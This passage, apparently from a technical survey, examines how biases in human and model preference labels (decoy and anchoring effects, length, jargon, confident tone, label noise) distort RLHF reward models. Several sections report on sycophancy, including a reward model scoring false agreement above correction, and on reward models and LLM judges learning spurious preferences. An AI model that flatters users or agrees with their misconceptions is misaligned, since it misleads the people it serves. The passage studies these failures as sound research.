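In the Boltzmann model, the log-odds of choosing the 12-hour battery over the 14-hour one equal β times the reward gap. The log-odds in the table are 0.66 for one group and −0.41 for the other. The reward gap is the same for both groups, and changing a positive β changes the size of the log-odds but not their sign. The model therefore can't produce both results, even if β differs between the groups.

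Giving each group its own β would work only if one β were negative, which would mean that the group's members seek out worse batteries. A flip rate below 50% wouldn't work either, because it leaves the better battery ahead. If the groups are the same size, the 12-hour battery wins 53% of the time overall, so a scalar noise model fitted to all the choices rates the batteries as almost equally good. Yet each group had a clear preference, which could have been predicted from a record of the third battery.

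### Do the effects survive outside the laboratory?

The attraction effect seems to depend on how people perceive the options. In *The Limits of Attraction*, Frederick, Lee and Baskin (2014) ran 19 tests with options that people could taste, see or recognize, and found no attraction effect in any of them. In one test, people sampled cherry and grape Kool-Aid, and some also sampled a watered-down grape. Adding the weak version lowered the share of people who chose normal grape from 53% to 39%, though the drop was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.06).

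They then kept the options the same and changed only how the probabilities were shown. People chose between a 73% chance of $197 and a 28% chance of $516, with or without a decoy that was slightly worse than the second gamble. When the probabilities appeared as numbers, the decoy raised the second gamble's share from 14% to 28%. When they appeared as shaded parts of a wheel, the share was 24% without the decoy and 26% with it. In a later test with wheels, half the participants first estimated each probability as a number, and the effect still did not appear. Frederick and colleagues also failed to replicate five published studies that had found the effect with more natural materials, two of them from Simonson and Tversky's 1992 paper.

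Other results are mixed. *Status Quo Bias and the Decoy Effect* (2020) found no decoy effect in choices between lotteries. In *Attraction to similar options*, participants chose the option that dominated the decoy 52% of the time, where chance was 50%. Only 7 of 38 people differed significantly from chance, and two of those seven chose the dominating option less often than chance. But *Preferential Attraction Effects With Visual Stimuli* (Brendl, Atasoy and Samson, 2022) cites experiments that found a modest effect when people judged the sizes of shapes, so the effect doesn't strictly require numerals. *The attraction effect in perceptual decision-making* argues that the effect occurs only when one option, taken as a whole, clearly dominates the decoy, and that many failed replications didn't meet this condition.

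Lang (2026), in *Context effects in consumer decision-making*, reviewed 460 assessments of 15 such effects and judged attraction and compromise the best supported. But the studies were unrealistic overall, most seriously because the choices often had no economic consequences.

Evaluators judge prose answers by reading them, much as people judge Kool-Aid by tasting it, and not from a number, as with a beer rated 50 out of 100. The attraction effect is therefore likely to be weaker for prose answers than in the classic experiments, unless the interface shows numerical scores beside each answer. This criticism applies less to the compromise effect, because Frederick and colleagues tested the attraction effect.

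### Adding terms for the other options

Seshadri and colleagues keep the exponential formula but let an option's utility depend on the set C that contains it:

u(x | C) = v(x) + Σ v(x | z),

where the sum runs over every other option z in C. The term v(x | z) measures how much the presence of z raises or lowers the appeal of x. If all these terms are zero, the model is the Boltzmann model again.

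In the pen example, if the money has a utility of 0, the nice pen's 36% share against the money's 64% gives the pen a utility of ln(36/64) = −0.58. With the plain pen present, the log-odds of choosing the nice pen over the money are ln(46/52) = −0.12, so the plain pen must have raised the nice pen's utility by 0.45 relative to the money. The bus example needs negative terms. If each bus lowers the other's utility by 0.69, driving keeps its half and the buses split the rest.

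*DeepHalo* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) classifies the three effects in the same way, with a positive term for attraction and a negative one for similarity. It treats compromise as a joint effect of both extremes on the option between them. Seshadri and colleagues point out that pairwise terms can capture compromise too. In the battery experiment, for example, they can do so if the 10-hour battery makes the 12-hour one more appealing and the 16-hour battery makes the 14-hour one more appealing.

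The extra terms add many parameters. For ten options, the Boltzmann model has 9 free parameters, the pairwise model has 89, and a model with a separate utility for every option in every possible set has 4,097. A separate term for each pair is also useless when every answer is new, as it usually is in RLHF. DeepHalo avoids this by using the features of the options. It averages them into a summary of the set and uses the summary to adjust each option's score. One layer of the network captures pairwise effects, and each further layer adds the effects of larger groups. *Learning Choice Functions* (Pfannschmidt, Gupta and Hüllermeier, 2019) also uses features, but it averages the pairwise terms instead of adding them up, so the adjustment doesn't grow with the number of options.

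The data must also include sets of different sizes. Seshadri and colleagues prove that choices from sets of a single size can't identify the pairwise model, however many choices are collected. A dataset of only best-of-four choices therefore can't separate the quality of the answers from their effects on one another without further assumptions.

As with loss aversion, a perfect fit doesn't show which behavior is the error. The plain pen may have distorted people's judgment or helped them notice how good the nice pen was. The share of people who chose each option doesn't even show whether the plain pen made the nice pen more attractive or the money less attractive. Kruis and colleagues built a model of each explanation, and both reproduced the experiment. The models differed on what people who had taken the nice pen would do if they could then choose between the money and the plain pen. In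 one model more than 90% took the money, and in the other a third took the plain pen. Asking this follow-up question can therefore distinguish explanations that the original data can't.

### Rankings and best-of-four choices

A comparison between two answers has no third option, so these effects can arise only if the interface displays something else, such as a reference answer. But many datasets of pairs start from larger sets of answers. For InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, OpenAI had labelers rank four to nine answers at a time and then split each ranking into pairs, which gave between six and 36 pairs per ranking. Each pair may reflect the other answers in the ranking, but a dataset that stores only the pairs doesn't show which answers those were. Storing an identifier for the original set with each pair takes almost no effort or space and keeps it possible to correct for their influence.

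The similarity effect is a particular risk when evaluators pick only the best answer. Suppose they see three near-identical answers and one in a different style, and half of them prefer each style. The different answer wins half the time, and each of the others wins one time in six. With β = 1, the Boltzmann model gives the different answer a reward 1.10 higher than each of the others, even though evaluators like the two styles equally.

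Splitting the result into three pairs, with the winner beating each loser, does not remove the mistake. In the recorded pairs between the different answer and any one of the others, the different answer wins three times out of four. Full rankings avoid the problem because evaluators who prefer the common style rank all three similar answers above the different one. Samples from a single language model often resemble one another, so best-of-four data could teach a reward model to favor answers just for being unusual.

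### Anchoring

*Anchoring* is the pull of a starting value on a later judgment. In a 1974 experiment, Tversky and Daniel Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune rigged to stop at 10 or 65. They asked participants whether African countries made up more or less than that percentage of United Nations members, then asked them to estimate the percentage. The median estimate was 25% after a 10 and 45% after a 65. Anchoring affects experts too. *The LLM Effect* (Choi, Akter and colleagues, 2024) cites a study in which initial information influenced the sentences that judges passed.

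A simple model of anchoring is

rating = (1 − w) × judgment + w × anchor,

where w is the weight of the anchor. The wheel experiment fits this with w = 0.36 and an unanchored judgment of about 34%. For two answers, A and B, the difference in ratings is

(1 − w) × (difference in judgments) + w × (difference in anchors).

If both answers have the same anchor, the second part is zero, and the anchor shrinks the gap without changing which answer is ahead. Suppose an evaluator with w = 0.3 thinks A deserves a 7 and B a 6. With a shared anchor of 5, the ratings are 6.4 and 5.7. If the evaluator chooses according to these ratings, the shrinkage has the same effect as multiplying β by 0.7, so a scalar noise model can absorb it.

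Different anchors can reverse the ranking. If the evaluator sees a suggested score of 4 for A and 8 for B, the ratings become 6.1 and 6.6, so B is rated higher even though it is the worse answer.

A shared anchor cancels out only if it has the same weight for both answers. Evaluators may give it more weight when an answer is hard to judge. With an anchor of 5, a weight of 0.6 for A and 0.1 for B would give ratings of 5.8 and 5.9, so A, the better answer, would lose because it was harder to judge.

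Earlier ratings can act as anchors too. Suppose the evaluator has just given a terrible answer a 2, and each new rating is anchored to the one before. A, which deserves a 7, gets 5.5. B, which deserves a 6, then gets 5.85. The terrible answer lowers the next rating, and lowers the one after that by less.

A bias toward the answer seen first adds a bonus b to that answer's log-odds of winning, like the default in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*. If b = 0.4, the first of two equally good answers wins 60% of the time. If a new system's answers always come first, the learned reward for that system is too high by 0.4/β. If the order is random, each answer gets the bonus equally often. With β = 1 and a reward gap of 1, the better answer then wins 72.4% of the time instead of 73.1%, which looks like slightly more noise. Showing evaluators the same pair in both orders reveals the bias.

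### Evidence from human labelers

Choi and colleagues measured how suggested labels influenced four policy experts. The experts assigned topics from a list of 20 to paragraphs of interviews about AI policy in India. Each expert labeled one interview unaided and another with GPT-4's suggestions already in place. Each interview was labeled by one expert unaided and by another with suggestions, so differences in difficulty between interviews did not affect the comparison.

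The experts' average agreement with GPT-4's labels rose from 43.9% without suggestions to 71.5% with them, measured by Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement. It rose for all four interviews, by 9 to 48 points. The experts also worked more than twice as fast with suggestions, at 225 words a minute instead of 96.

Choi and colleagues attribute the rise to anchoring, but some of it could be genuine help, since a suggestion may remind an expert of a topic they would have missed but endorse on reflection. The study had no independently correct labels that could separate the two. An earlier stage of the study gives some support to anchoring. Two experts who drew up topic lists with GPT-4's help mostly merged or deleted its topics and added few of their own. The final list, which all four experts agreed on, contained five topics that GPT-4 had missed, including policing and surveillance.

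A suggestion such as "answer A is better" is harmful in preference data because it gives each answer a different anchor. If the suggestion comes from a reward model, evaluators may pass its mistakes back to it as apparently independent human judgments. Asking evaluators to explain their choice is a weak safeguard, since people in choice-blindness experiments often defend an option they did not pick.

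Past answers can also influence later ones over a longer period. Two weeks after their experiment, Huber and colleagues asked 93 of the students to choose again without the decoys. These students had picked the favored option 56% of the time with the decoy and now picked it 53% of the time without it. The gap was only 3 points, compared with 9 between separate groups. Huber and colleagues think many students repeated their earlier choices. If so, asking the same evaluators twice will understate how much the other options matter, and it is better to show different sets to different people.

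When experts rate several qualities of the same text, each rating may have only a modest effect on the others. *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators* (Stureborg, Alikaniotis and Suhara, 2024) reports a correlation of 0.315 between experts' ratings of coherence and factual consistency in news summaries. Some of that correlation could reflect real differences in quality, since a better summary may be both more coherent and more consistent. But the experts gave most summaries a 4 or 5 out of 5 for consistency, and such a narrow range can hide a stronger relationship.

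### Language models as judges

Language models may make human-like errors for different reasons than people do, so their results should be considered separately. *Instructed to Bias* (2023) adapts the beer experiment's design to language models trained to follow instructions, and reports that this training can make models show biases similar to people's.

Stureborg and colleagues had GPT-4 score the same summaries for coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance in a single output. Its coherence and consistency scores had a correlation of 0.979, about three times the figure for the human experts. When a language model generates a score, its input includes the scores it has already given, so each one can act as an anchor for the next. In a second test, GPT-3.5's coherence scores agreed best with the experts' when coherence came first, with a rank correlation of 0.400, compared with 0.359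 in third place and 0.368 in fourth. Both models date from 2023 and newer ones may behave differently, but scoring each quality in a separate output prevents this carry-over for any model.

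## Errors tied to features of the answer: length, flattery and confident tone

A designer can shuffle the order of two answers or hide a suggested score, but can't remove an answer's length or tone before the evaluator reads it. These features are also part of the text that a reward model scores, so the model can easily learn evaluators' bias toward long, flattering or confident answers.

### The additive feature model

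The simplest model of such errors adds a term for each feature to the true reward r:

perceived value = r + Σ b·f,

where f measures a feature, such as length in hundreds of words, and the coefficient b is the evaluator's bias toward it. With β = 1, the evaluator chooses answer A over answer B with probability

P(A over B) = σ(Δr + Σ b·Δf),

where Δ stands for A's value minus B's. The maximum-entropy argument gave the same formula for a modeler who knows that evaluators favor long answers.

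If analysts knew Δr, they could estimate b by logistic regression, which finds the coefficients that make the observed choices most probable. In practice they need a stand-in for quality, and the estimate of b can include the effect of any quality the stand-in misses.

Suppose evaluators compare two answers about a new medicine. Answer A covers four facts the patient needs in 400 words, and answer B covers two in 200 words. Each fact adds 0.5 to the true reward, and the evaluators' bias toward length adds 0.2 per 100 words. The log-odds for A are 2 × 0.5 + 2 × 0.2 = 1.4, so A wins 80% of the time. An analyst who looks only at length would attribute the whole 1.4 to the 200 extra words and estimate a bias of 0.7 per 100 words, more than three times the real one.

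Pairs in which length and content vary separately help, but more pairs like this one don't. If both answers cover two points, the 400-word one wins 60% of the time because of length bias alone. If both have 200 words and only A covers four points, A wins 73% of the time on merit.

Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026) prove a general version of this problem in *BA-DPO*. They give each evaluator a separate bias toward a chosen attribute, such as length, and let the reward be any function of the prompt and the answer. Suppose that on the same pair one evaluator picks the longer answer with log-odds of 1.2 and another with log-odds of 0.4. Their biases differ by 0.8, but they could be 1.2 and 0.4 with nothing coming from the reward, or 0.8 and 0 with the reward adding 0.4 to each. The defaults in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* have a similar ambiguity. Comparisons therefore show how evaluators'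 biases differ, but not how much bias they share. Ferrara and colleagues call the choice of how much to attribute to shared bias a normative one, which the labels can't settle.

Studies of human data have used several stand-ins for quality. Some use the average strength of the model that wrote each answer, some use an automatic grader's description of the answers, and some edit an answer so that little changes except one feature.

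### Length in human preference data

Early reports disagreed about whether people favor longer answers. *Verbosity Bias in Preference Labeling by Large Language Models* (Saito, Wataoka and colleagues, 2023) found that crowdworkers tended to favor them in HH-RLHF, a public dataset of human choices about which of two answers was more helpful. GPT-4 favored length more than the crowdworkers did, and often picked the longer answer even when they had picked the shorter one. But *Peering Through Preferences* (2023) found no discernible difference in average length between the answers people preferred and those they rejected.

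Larger studies since then show a clear preference for longer answers. Ferrara and colleagues analyzed 30,847 judgments by 227 people in a public dataset called MultiPref. When one answer had at least 1.5 times as many words as the other, it won about 73% of the time (log-odds of 0.99). In Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025), users of a chat application compared two models' answers in the middle of their own conversations. An answer 2,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) longer than its rival won 67% of the time, and one 2,000 tokens shorter won 20% of the time. These are raw win rates, so they include any real advantage the longer answers had.

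*Does style matter?* (LMSYS, 2024) tried to remove some of the advantage that length and formatting give an answer on Chatbot Arena, a website LMSYS ran where people vote between answers from two anonymous models. The regression has one coefficient for each model's strength and one for each of four style features. It measures the difference in length as a share of the two answers' combined length, so 20 extra tokens count for more between short answers than between long ones. On a common scale, the coefficient for length was 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headers and 0.019 for bold text. Controlling for style moved GPT-4o mini from 6th place to 11th and Claude 3 Opus from 16th to 10th.

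The features are correlated, so their individual coefficients are hard to interpret. When LMSYS left length out of the regression, the coefficient for lists rose from 0.031 to 0.111, presumably because answers with lists tend to be long.

The model coefficients also can't remove all differences in quality, because they capture how good a model is on average, and a model's longer answers may be better than its shorter ones. LMSYS gives the example of a reasoning question, where working through the steps makes an answer both longer and better. Arena gives a similar warning about its later control for positive tone.

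Scale AI's regression also found that users preferred answers that took longer to load. Scale AI suggests that users may associate a longer wait with a more thorough answer, though some unmeasured difference could also explain the result. A reward model that receives only the text has no information about loading time, but it can still learn to reward features of the text that slow answers share.

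When labels favor longer answers, the trained model can pick up the same preference. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) cites early work by Singhal and colleagues as evidence that learned rewards rise with length and that the resulting policies become verbose. In one experiment by Ferrara and colleagues, training on the MultiPref comparisons lengthened a small model's average answer from 289 tokens to 385.

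### Agreement with the user

*Sycophancy* is the tendency of a model to seek approval in unwanted ways, for example by agreeing with a user who is wrong. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) looked for its origin in human preference data. They had GPT-4 compare 15,000 pairs of answers from HH-RLHF on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful, more empathetic or closer to the user's views. They then fitted a logistic regression to predict the human choices from all the features. It correctly predicted 71.3% of the choices not used for fitting, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter reward model.

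No single feature changed an answer's chance of winning by more than about six percentage points, other things being equal. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the most predictive features. Truthfulness also raised an answer's chances.

Sharma and colleagues also wrote 266 prompts in which a user states a misconception. Crowdworkers chose between an answer that explained the mistake and a persuasive answer that agreed with it. They usually preferred the correction, but less reliably when the misconception was harder to recognize. The crowdworkers weren't the users who stated the misconceptions, and they couldn't look anything up, so those who chose wrongly may have been fooled by the persuasive answer rather than pleased to be agreed with.

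The reward model used to train Claude 2 was itself trained partly on human comparisons. For 95% of the misconceptions tested, it scored a false answer that agreed with the user higher than a bare correction. It usually scored a correction higher than the false answer when the correction came with an explanation, but for the hardest misconceptions it still scored the false answer higher 45% of the time.

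Agreeing with a user is an error only when the user's claim is wrong or needs qualifying. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues therefore separated valid claims from invalid and contested ones in three datasets (*From Preference Data to Personalization*, 2026). An automatic grader rated each answer on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit validation. On 299 test items, the grader matched the majority of three human labelers 92% of the time.

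The table shows how often the more agreeable answer was preferred minus how often the less agreeable one was, in percentage points.

| Claims by the user | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested moral or interpersonal claims | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

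The overall preference for agreement is small, and much of it concerns valid claims, where agreeing is right. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the data don't support the simple view that people generally reward flattery. They also cite Cheng and colleagues, who found small differences in the same direction in four datasets.

But the Chatbot Arena figure for invalid moral claims is large. Such a claim might come from a user who has treated a friend badly and wants to hear otherwise. Chatbot Arena voters judge answers to their own questions, whereas HH-RLHF crowdworkers judged as if they had written the requests. Community Alignment recruited people in five countries to study differences in values. Bhattacharjee and colleagues think these roles may explain part of the contrast between the datasets. The datasets also contain different prompts and answers, and the figures aren't adjusted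 for length or other features, so the comparison can't isolate the cause.

A single coefficient for agreement would fit these data badly. If a designer estimated one from all of Chatbot Arena and subtracted its effect from the reward, the corrected reward would penalize agreement with true claims and still favor agreement with some false ones. A better model has separate coefficients for true and false claims, so someone has to check which claims are true.

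Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) prove in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* that if the learned reward on average favors endorsing a false belief over correcting it, even slightly, then light optimization is enough to make the policy more sycophantic.

### Confident tone

People may prefer a confident answer because they like confidence or because they overlook its mistakes. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, found evidence that people overlook mistakes. They had language models write summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, with hidden instructions to sound authoritative in some cases and cautious in others. One group of crowdworkers rated each text's overall quality, and another marked its errors. The researchers themselves also checked a sample of 300 texts for each type of error.

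The crowdworkers found fewer factual errors than the researchers did, and the gap was larger for assertive texts. The crowdworkers reported more factual errors in cautious texts than in ordinary ones, while the researchers found fewer. Hosking and colleagues noted that the cautious texts tended to be shorter and to make fewer claims that could be wrong. The researchers knew what they were testing, so their labels are not a perfect standard, but they are probably more accurate than the crowdworkers'.

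Ratings of assertiveness and quality had a correlation of 0.68. This doesn't show that confidence raised the quality ratings, because good texts may sound more assertive. In a separate part of the study, factual errors lowered the overall ratings much less than refusals to answer did. An overall rating may therefore contain little information about accuracy, even when tone doesn't distort it.

If a confident tone raises an answer's score by making errors harder to notice, the additive model describes its effect poorly. Suppose each factual error should lower an answer's score by 1, and an evaluator notices 70% of the errors in a cautious answer but only 40% of those in a confident one. If each answer contains two errors, the evaluator subtracts 1.4 from the cautious one and 0.8 from the confident one. With β = 1, the evaluator then prefers the confident answer 65% of the time. If neither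 answer contains an error, tone makes no difference. A fixed coefficient for confidence would be too small for the first pair and too large for the second. The model needs a term that multiplies confidence by the number of errors, and fitting that term requires checking the facts in at least a sample of answers.

### Changing one feature at a time

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, used edited answers to compare people's preferences with those of models. They studied five features:

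- length, in the sense of extra words that add little
- structure, such as numbered lists
- jargon
- sycophancy, or excessive agreement with the user
- vagueness, meaning many broad claims in place of a few specific ones.

Bharadwaj and colleagues had GPT-4o write an answer, rewrite it to strengthen one feature, and then rewrite the result to weaken that feature. They compared the two rewrites with each other rather than with the original, so that side effects of rewriting would appear in both. Three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature, and the majority decided. Crowdworkers judged four of the features, but the researchers judged vagueness themselves because those questions were about research on language processing.

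The table compares people with four reward models, all trained on the same collection of preference data.

| Feature that the edit strengthened | Reward models preferred that version | People preferred that version |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 60.1% | 33.7% |
| Jargon | 47.5% | 20.9% |
| Vagueness | about 61% | much less often than the models |
| Structure | 89.5% | about as often as the models |
| Sycophancy | somewhat less often than people | about 50% |

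The human figures leave out ties and split votes, which leaves 89 pairs for length. The 33.7% therefore has a margin of error of about ten points, but even the top of that range is well below the reward models' rate.

Across all five features, the reward models disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of pairs. For sycophancy, they disagreed with people 40.6% of the time. The reward models and people chose the flattering version about equally often but on different pairs, so comparing the overall rates would miss the disagreement. Bharadwaj and colleagues also tested the language models GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet as judges, and these chose the flattering version roughly 75% to 85% of the time.

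In a sample of 2,500 comparisons from the training data, the answer with jargon won 54.4% of the time when the other had none. But in the edited pairs, people chose the version with more jargon only 20.9% of the time. A likely explanation is that jargon often comes with expertise in ordinary data, much as length came with useful content in the medicine example. A reward model that learns to reward jargon will still do so when the expertise is missing.

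This explanation doesn't work as well for length. The correlation between length and people's choices was about the same in the training sample as in the edited pairs, so an imbalance in the labels probably isn't the main reason the reward models favored longer answers.

The edits also changed more than length. The instruction was to make the answer longer and change nothing else, but the paper's example of a padded answer about exercise adds a recommendation to do at least 30 minutes a day and replaces plain phrases with clumsy ones such as "cardiovascular system functionality". The extra information would make people like the longer version more, though the clumsy wording would have the opposite effect.

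### Is a preference for length an error?

Evaluators who prefer a longer answer because it covers more are not making an error if they would still prefer it on reflection. A correction that removes the whole effect of length would remove that preference too. In the medicine example, subtracting 0.7 per 100 words would make the two answers look equally good, although A is better by 1.

*Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024) estimates what an automatic judge would have preferred if both answers had been the same length. This correction raised the correlation between the judge's ranking of models and Chatbot Arena's from 0.94 to 0.98, which suggests that the judge favored longer answers more than people do. The comparison can't show whether people favor them too much, because Chatbot Arena's votes reflect people's own preference for length.

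In some tasks, length is part of what the designer wants. *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data* (2026) compares specially trained models with a baseline. The trained models' answers averaged about 340 words and the baseline's averaged 152, and longer answers were more likely to win. But the rubric asked for completeness and good reasoning, and the trained models were supposed to give context and distinguish scholarly positions, which takes more words. The paper acknowledges that verbosity may still have contributed to their wins.

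In the clinical comparisons in *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026), the preferred answers were systematically longer but not better on the measures most important for safety.

An experiment with practicing lawyers comes closest to testing the effect of length directly. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 write legal documents at three levels of quality. The better document was almost always longer, so the lawyers could have preferred it for its quality or its length. The researchers then replaced the weaker document with a new version that was longer than the better one, and twelve of the lawyers judged pairs again. Over 300 matched judgments, the better document's win rate fell from 70.3% to 43.7%.

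Yang and colleagues split the result with a simple model in which length adds L points to the longer document's win rate and everything else adds Q points to the better one's:

50 + Q + L = 70.3 and 50 + Q − L = 43.7.

The solution is L = 13.3 and Q = 7.0, so about two thirds of the better document's original advantage was associated with length. Some of that association may not be bias, because a model that has to write a longer document may add useful analysis that the lawyers were right to value.

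The number of extra words seemed to matter little. In the original comparisons, the better document won 64% of the time in the quarter of pairs with the smallest difference in length and 66% in the quarter with the largest. The lawyers may therefore have responded to which document was longer rather than how much longer it was. If so, a model that multiplies a coefficient by the difference in words would overcorrect the pairs with the largest differences in length.

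Bharadwaj and colleagues' crowdworkers preferred the shorter version two times out of three, which seems to contradict the lawyers' choices, but both groups might be responding sensibly to what the extra words contained. The crowdworkers were reading answers to one-sentence questions, and the longer versions were supposed to add nothing new. The lawyers were judging professional work, in which an omission can have serious consequences, and the longer versions they read were written from scratch.

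The right coefficient for length may therefore depend on the prompt. Saito and colleagues found that GPT-4's preference for length followed a different pattern for each of three writing prompts, and concluded that adjusting for length would be hard without knowing the pattern for each prompt. None of these studies sorts prompts by whether the user wanted a long answer, as Bhattacharjee and colleagues sorted claims by whether agreement was appropriate. A designer could do this by having people label a sample of prompts before seeing any answers, then estimating the length coefficient separately for prompts that call for detail and prompts that don't.

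Treating all length as error can cause other problems. When Lamparth and colleagues penalized length during training, the model gave shorter answers but also became overconfident and less accurate on open-ended questions.

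## Which errors average out: the algebra and a worked example

The usual remedy for unreliable labels is to collect more of them, which reduces some errors but has no effect on others. An example with a single pair of answers shows why.

Answer A is better than answer B by 1 unit of true reward, and β = 1, so an evaluator with no other fault picks A 73.1% of the time. Now consider two groups of evaluators with different faults. People in one group reverse 20% of their labels, whatever the answers are. People in the other never reverse a label, but they add 0.5 to an answer's value for every 100 words, and B is 300 words longer than A. The extra words therefore add 1.5, a stronger preference for length than Ferrara and colleagues measured. The probability of choosing A is

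- with flips: 0.2 + 0.6 × σ(1) = 0.639
- with the length bonus: σ(1 − 1.5) = σ(−0.5) = 0.378.

A learner that assumes the Bradley-Terry model with β = 1 and accounts for neither fault estimates the reward gap as the log-odds of A's win rate.

| | No fault | 20% flips | Length bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| One evaluator picks A | 73.1% | 63.9% | 37.8% |
| Fitted gap, A minus B | 1 | 0.57 | −0.5 |
| A majority of 101 evaluators picks A | over 99.99% | 99.8% | under 1% |

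The random flips shrink A's lead but don't erase it. The length bonus puts B ahead, so asking 101 people makes the wrong verdict almost certain.

The same holds for other gaps and flip rates. As long as ε is below one half, the probability ε + (1 − 2ε)σ(βΔr) is above one half whenever A is better. If ε is exactly one half, the labels are random, and if it is higher, they favor the worse option more often than not. A directional error reverses the order whenever it outweighs the true gap, which happens here once B is more than 200 words longer. If the same people make both random flips and the directional error, A wins 42.7% of the time and the fitted gap is −0.30, so the flips also shrink the reversed gap.

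### What more labels can fix

Random flips mean that learning requires more data. Without them, the majority in a group of 23 people picks A 99% of the time. With 20% flips, reaching 99% takes about 70 people. Luo, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks*, prove a related upper bound on regret. The bound falls as the reward model's squared error falls, and it falls faster when people prefer the best option more clearly. With no assumption about clear preferences, cutting the squared error by a factor of 1,000 cuts the bound by a factor of only 10. In the limit where preferences are always clear, the same cut in squared error reduces the bound by a factor of 1,000.

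When evaluators share a length bias, more labels make the estimate more precise but don't remove the bias. The same is true of steep discounting. After 10,000 labels, the fitted gap is about −0.5, with a margin of error of 0.04, while the true gap is 1.

A bias has to be shared to have this effect. Suppose half the evaluators add 0.5 per 100 words and the other half subtract it. The first group chooses A 37.8% of the time and the second 92.4%, which averages to 65.1% and gives a fitted gap of 0.62. Every evaluator has a strong length bias, yet the pooled labels for this pair look much like those of people who sometimes press the wrong key.

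Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) apply this reasoning to stress in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggesting that people who label distressing material for long periods may come to prefer answers that offer immediate comfort. If a fraction f of the labels comes from people in that state, and the state raises the probability of choosing the comforting answer by δ, the pooled probability rises by fδ no matter how many people take part. With f = 20% and δ = 15 percentage points, an even split becomes 53 to 47, which gives a fitted gap of 0.12. These values are illustrative, and nobody has measured the effect in preference data.

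Shared working conditions can also make evaluators' errors correlated, which is a separate problem. In Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk's example, 1,000 people work in groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 within each group. Their labels are about as informative as those of 48 independent people. The correlation widens the margin of error without biasing the estimate, so recruiting from more groups helps, though it wouldn't reduce a bias that all the groups share.

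### When noise is harmless

The flips in the example do little harm partly because the same rule applies to every pair. Kallus (2025), in *Semiparametric Preference Optimization*, writes the general case as

P(A over B) = Φ(r(A) − r(B)),

where Φ is an unknown increasing curve. It may have any such shape, provided that nothing about the answers affects the choice except their reward gap. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove that noise of this kind preserves the order. Suppose the errors in how people value the options are independent and have the same ordinary distribution for every option, such as a normal one. Then a Bradley-Terry model fitted to unlimited comparisons, spread evenly over all pairs, ranks the options by their average value.

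That result gives every option its own free score, but a reward model must score new answers from their features. Li and Duan's *Regression Analysis Under Link Violation* (1989) covers the case where an outcome depends on the features only through one weighted sum, and the analyst assumes the wrong curve between that sum and the outcome. It shows that many standard methods, including logistic regression, still recover the weights up to a common multiplier. If the reward is a weighted sum of features, the wrong curve may therefore halve all the weights, but their ratios stay the same, so a correct fact is still worth the same number of words.

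The result holds under three conditions. The loss function must be convex (bowl-shaped), its average must have a proper minimum, and, among pairs with the same reward gap, the average difference in each feature must be a linear function of that gap. Normally distributed features satisfy the third condition. Simulations in *Semiparametric analysis for paired comparisons with covariates* (2026) show a broadly similar pattern. Assuming logistic noise when the noise was normal biased one competitor's estimated strength by more than 0.16, but the estimated effects of the competitors' features stayed unbiased.

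Preference data can easily violate the third condition. Suppose an extra correct fact is worth 1, avoiding a dangerous mistake is worth 3, and each pair in the dataset differs in only one of these ways. With 20% of labels flipped, the fitted weights are 0.57 and 1.22. Their ratio falls from 3 to about 2 because flips keep every win rate below 80%, which compresses large gaps more than small ones. Three extra facts should exactly offset one dangerous mistake, but under the learned reward they are worth 1.71, more than the 1.22 lost by making the mistake.

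Including the right flip rate in the likelihood would remove this distortion. Without it, the distortion depends on the data. Duan and Li (1991), in *A Bias Bound for Least Squares Linear Regression*, derive a limit on the error for one simple method, ordinary least squares. The "robust" standard errors that statisticians often report with a doubtful model don't solve the problem. Guggisberg (2018), in *Misspecified Discrete Choice Models and Huber-White Standard Errors*, explains that an accurate margin of error is not much use when the estimates themselves converge to the wrong values, as they usually do in a misspecified choice model.

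Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a policy directly on comparisons and assumes the Bradley-Terry curve. Kallus tested what happens when that assumption is wrong. Simulated evaluators judged 1,000 pairs, using curves that ranged from Bradley-Terry to one that was almost flat for small gaps. The policy's average reward fell as the true curve moved away from Bradley-Terry. A method that estimated the curve from the data did best throughout. DPO also did worse in a small experiment with a 0.6-billion-parameter language model.

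If the amount of noise depends on the options, the learner can even rank them in the wrong order. Suppose a dataset compares A and B only with a third answer, C. A is better than C by 3, but it is so technical that evaluators flip 40% of their labels. B is better than C by only 1, but it is easy to judge, and evaluators flip 5%. A beats C 59% of the time and B beats C 71% of the time, so the learner ranks B above A. Random flips move a good answer's win rate towards one half, so the higher flip rate for A is enough to reverse the ranking, even if evaluators have no bias towards simple answers.

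### Hidden aims and the Borda count

Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term *hidden context* for anything that affects a judgment but is missing from the reward model's input, such as who the evaluator is or what instructions they followed. They prove that with hidden context, a standard Bradley-Terry fit ranks options by *Borda count*, a score from voting theory that here is an option's average probability of beating another option. As before, the proof assumes unlimited comparisons spread evenly over all pairs.

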